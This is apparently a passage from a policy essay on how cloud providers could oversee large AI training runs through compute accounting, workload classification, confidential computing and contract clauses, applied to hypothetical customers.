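*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists four gaps in compute thresholds, drawn from earlier research. Developers can fine-tune a model in small runs, transfer abilities from a larger model, enlarge a model after its first round of training, or let a finished model do more computing for each answer. They do all of these for ordinary commercial reasons, so a threshold can miss a capable model even if nobody is trying to avoid it.

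A fixed compute threshold also weakens over time. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and cost roughly $15 million instead of $139 million. Whoever wrote the clause would have to keep revising it.

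### What a provider can observe

Heim and colleagues divide technical checks into compute accounting, which estimates how much computing a customer has used, and workload classification, which tries to identify what kind of job the customer ran.

The simplest form of compute accounting uses only the customer's bill. The provider multiplies the number of chips by their maximum speed, the hours of use and an assumed level of efficiency. The result is an upper limit for any single training run, because the customer may have split the computing across many jobs. This limit is enough to rule out almost every customer. A customer that rented 1,000 GPUs for a year used at most 8.8 million GPU-hours, about an eighth of what a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs in the example above.

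For the few customers left, the provider can measure how busy the chips were, how much data moved through their memory, and how much power they drew. Estimates still vary a good deal. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, or 130 million GPU-hours, which is nearly twice the figure in the worked example. Their assumed efficiency of 34%, instead of 40%, explains only a small part of the gap. A notice clause should therefore specify how to count, or a customer near the threshold could choose whichever method suited it.

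Workload classification works because large training runs look unusual from the outside. They keep thousands of chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, with regular patterns of data exchange between the chips and little traffic to the internet. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that they often already collect data on this activity to keep their services running well. Classifiers built on a public dataset from an MIT supercomputer recognised AI workloads with 95% accuracy. But the researchers had run most of the labelled jobs themselves, on few types of hardware. Heim and colleagues also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a provider has to report its findings to a regulator.

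Later results are better. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine basic readings, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, without access to the code, training data or model parameters. It performed worse when the researchers disguised the training. Their tests used at most eight GPUs at a time, so they provide little direct evidence about a run on 25,000.

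The classifier also wrongly labelled about 3% of non-training jobs as training. A provider that checked 10,000 such jobs would get about 300 false alarms, which is one reason to use billing records to find the largest workloads first and classify only those.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the electrical current with a probe instead of relying on readings from the chip. Their classifier separated training from running a finished model and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy on AI models it had not seen before. An outsider can take these measurements without trusting the GPU operator's software. A regulator checking Google's or Microsoft's own training might need that, though a provider checking a customer hardly does.

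None of these methods shows what the training data is about. Customer B's fine-tuning on virus data would look much like a bank's fine-tuning of the same model on customer complaints.

| What the provider wants to know | Main evidence | Ansari's rating of the method, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is, and its stated purpose | Identity and ownership checks | Possible in the near term |
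| How much computing it used | Billing and hardware records | Usable now |
| Whether it was training a model | Workload classification | Usable now with cooperative customers |
| Which data it used, and how the model did in safety tests | The customer's word, or confidential computing | Needs research and development |

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing might let a customer prove something about its data or tests without revealing them. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that the provider's software cannot look into. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware encrypts the customer's memory with keys that the provider's software never holds. When a program starts, the hardware also measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.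 This step, called attestation, lets someone verify remotely which program is running.

Suppose a developer and its cloud provider agree on a program that tests models for dangerous biological knowledge. The developer runs it inside the protected environment, and the hardware signs a statement that this exact program tested this exact model and produced a given score. The provider learns only the score. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks in such environments.

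A certificate could also describe the training itself. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists facts that a developer could record and sign, including the versions of the datasets and code, the type of chip, the start and end times, and a digital fingerprint of the finished model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) says that a limited tool for certifying which code and data produced a model already exists. Proving that a training run did not happen is harder. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a developer could account for every job in its data centres and show that together they use the full capacity, which would leave no room for an undeclared run.

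A fingerprint shows that Customer B used a particular dataset, but not whether the dataset is dangerous, so someone would have to examine the data or write a program to scan it inside the protected environment. A certificate also cannot cover what B does with the model after copying it to another machine.

The technology is improving quickly. In September 2025, only Azure and Google Cloud offered Nvidia's confidential H100s for production use, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* now lists support on three generations of hardware (Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin). In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured almost no slowdown in the core arithmetic on a Blackwell machine, but data moved in and out of a GPU at about a fifth of the normal speed. They tested finished models, whose output fell by 13% to 27%, so the slowdown for training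 is less clear.

Scale is the larger problem for a run like Customer A's. Yin and Wang worked with protected groups of up to eight GPUs and did not study the links between servers. A run on 25,000 GPUs would need more than 3,000 such groups. Even within a group, the customer could not yet verify the software that controls the connections between the chips. Nvidia says its newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection across a full rack of 72 GPUs. The programme of the CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference held in June, describes it as a challenge to attest dozens of chips as one trusted system. It also mentions Nvidia's method for linking several machines.

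For now, confidential computing suits small runs better than large ones. Customer B's fine-tuning would take about five hours on eight GPUs, which fits inside one of the groups that Yin and Wang tested. That helps because small runs are the ones that fall below a compute threshold. But B has no reason to use confidential computing, because no provider asks for such a proof.

SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology found that someone with physical access to a server can undermine these protections, including Nvidia's attestation. Unlike an ordinary cloud customer, a company that trains models in its own data centre always has that access, so outsiders should trust its certificates less.

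### Providers as record keepers, verifiers and enforcers

Heim and colleagues want to combine these methods to oversee the largest AI workloads. Providers would protect models from theft and also take on three roles that banks already have in fighting money laundering.

As record keepers, cloud providers would know who their largest customers are and how much computing each one uses. These records would fill a gap, since Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on figures that developers reported themselves. Egan and Heim (2023) had earlier worked out the identity checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Ansari describes their plan for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the legal threshold. If a warning were set at a quarter of 10²⁶ FLOP, the run in the worked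 example would trigger it after 29 days, with almost three months of training left.

As verifiers, providers would check what customers tell them. A customer that wanted a cluster large enough for frontier training would first prove its identity and declare what it planned to run. The provider would then compare the declaration with its own measurements and follow up if the two didn't match or the classifier was unsure. Heim and colleagues think occasional spot checks may be enough for less risky customers. They would let providers report to the government only with reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, which is narrower than the proposed US rule on reporting foreign customers' training runs.

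As enforcers, providers could refuse to supply a large cluster until the developer proved that it had notified the government. If a problem came up later, they could stop one workload, reduce the customer's computing power or close the account. Heim and colleagues also suggest that providers write conditions on AI development into their own terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a law. All four model clauses are conditions of this kind. Each would also need a matching right for the provider to stop a run, a right that CoreWeave mostly gave up in its contract with OpenAI.

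Heim and colleagues present the scheme as a concept for debate, not a finished policy. Its weakest part is probably enforcement. Providers keep records and check identities for their own reasons, but they have little incentive to cut off a paying customer.

### How the clauses would apply to the invented customers

Suppose Customer A's general-purpose model takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to pretrain, at a cost of about $278 million. Customers B and C fine-tune existing models on virus data. B uses rented GPUs, and C uses its provider's platform.

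| Clause | Customer A | Customer B | Customer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability ban | Could breach it without knowing | Could foresee a breach | Could foresee a breach |
| Notice above 10²⁶ FLOP | Must notify | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Framework and tests | Must publish, test and confirm | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Duty to answer questions | Applies | Applies, if the provider asks | Applies, if the provider asks |

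The capability ban is the only clause that could forbid any of the three models, and it is hard to apply to all of them. A can't know in advance whether its model will pick up dangerous knowledge of virology. B and C know more about the risk, but they could reasonably say that the wording doesn't cover their models, because predicting mutations is of little use to someone without specialist training. The provider would then have to settle a question about biology that experts disagree on.

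The notice clause and the framework condition work well for A. The provider can confirm the size of A's run from its own records, and A is a large business that would rather publish a document than lose its supplier. The two clauses do nothing about B and C, whose runs are more than three million times smaller than A's.

Only the duty to answer questions applies to all three, but the provider has to know whom to ask. To find out, it could ask everyone who rents GPUs or fine-tunes a hosted model whether their training data includes research on how viruses infect people or spread between them. B and C would say yes, and the provider could then ask how they plan to store the model and whether they intend to publish it. Microsoft already does something similar for its restricted services. Somebody planning an attack would lie, but the provider could then close the account for the lie alone.

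### Objections

**Privacy.** Customers might fear that a provider would use these clauses as an excuse to look at their data. None of the four requires that, and the readings that Rahman and Tajdari used reveal nothing directly about a model's contents. But the size and timing of an unreleased model's training run are also valuable secrets, and CoreWeave has promised OpenAI not to collect statistics that reveal confidential information. Heim and colleagues accept that providers would need to state in their terms what they collect and how they use it. That seems sufficient for notice, where the customer supplies the main facts. It is less convincing for constant monitoring of everyone's GPUs, which would be hard to justify when providers can rule out nearly all customers from their bills alone.

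**Cost to small developers.** If writing a framework and running the tests costs $500,000, that adds less than 0.4% to the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run but 36% to the cost of a 10²⁴ FLOP run. A high threshold therefore protects small developers almost completely, but it misses models like DeepSeek-V3. A provider could also set two thresholds, requiring notice from 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP and the framework only from 10²⁶. Answering a few questions should cost little for a run of any size, as long as the provider doesn't delay access to the machines while it reads the answers.

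**Splitting work among providers.** A customer could divide a large run so that no single provider sees enough of it to ask for notice. Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so a developer would need more than ten large providers to stay below a threshold set just above current models. Their argument holds for a run far above the threshold, but a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could stay below it if split between just two providers.

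Seferis and Fist give a more thorough reply. They assume that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training, that these providers verify their customers' identities, and that they report large workloads to each other or to a central body, using codes in place of names. The providers could then add up the parts of a split run. They would also examine workloads below the legal limit, from about 10²⁴ FLOP if the limit were 10²⁶, and track how fast a customer was computing. Seferis and Fist conclude that this would probably expose most attempts to split a run, but they argue from the providers' known capabilities and did not test the method on real cloud data.

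The assumption that providers share reports matters most, and they have only partly put it into practice. Because they are competitors, exchanging details of their customers' training could raise antitrust problems. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that methods that let distant machines train together with little communication also make it easier to split a run, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. Seferis and Fist concede that their method could fail if the parts of a run hardly needed to communicate, and that it does not deal with people who cheaply remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

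The words "whoever supplies it" in the notice clause partly solve this problem without requiring providers to cooperate. A developer that split its training run among several providers without notifying them would breach its contract with each one. The providers might not notice at the time, but an employee could report the breach, and a large company would be taking a considerable legal risk just to avoid giving notice.

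Developers have good reason not to want Google or Amazon, which build competing models, to decide whether their training is safe. This is a strong objection to the capability ban, which would leave that decision to the provider. A notice requirement would need almost no judgement from the provider, and the framework condition would need little if an independent tester did the checking.

Heim and colleagues would separate checking from punishment, and would set formal rules on when a developer may lose access, with a way to appeal. When the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners, they worry that the provider will be too lenient, so they recommend outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers. For example, Amazon could have a commercial reason to overlook breaches by Anthropic, which rents computing power from it.
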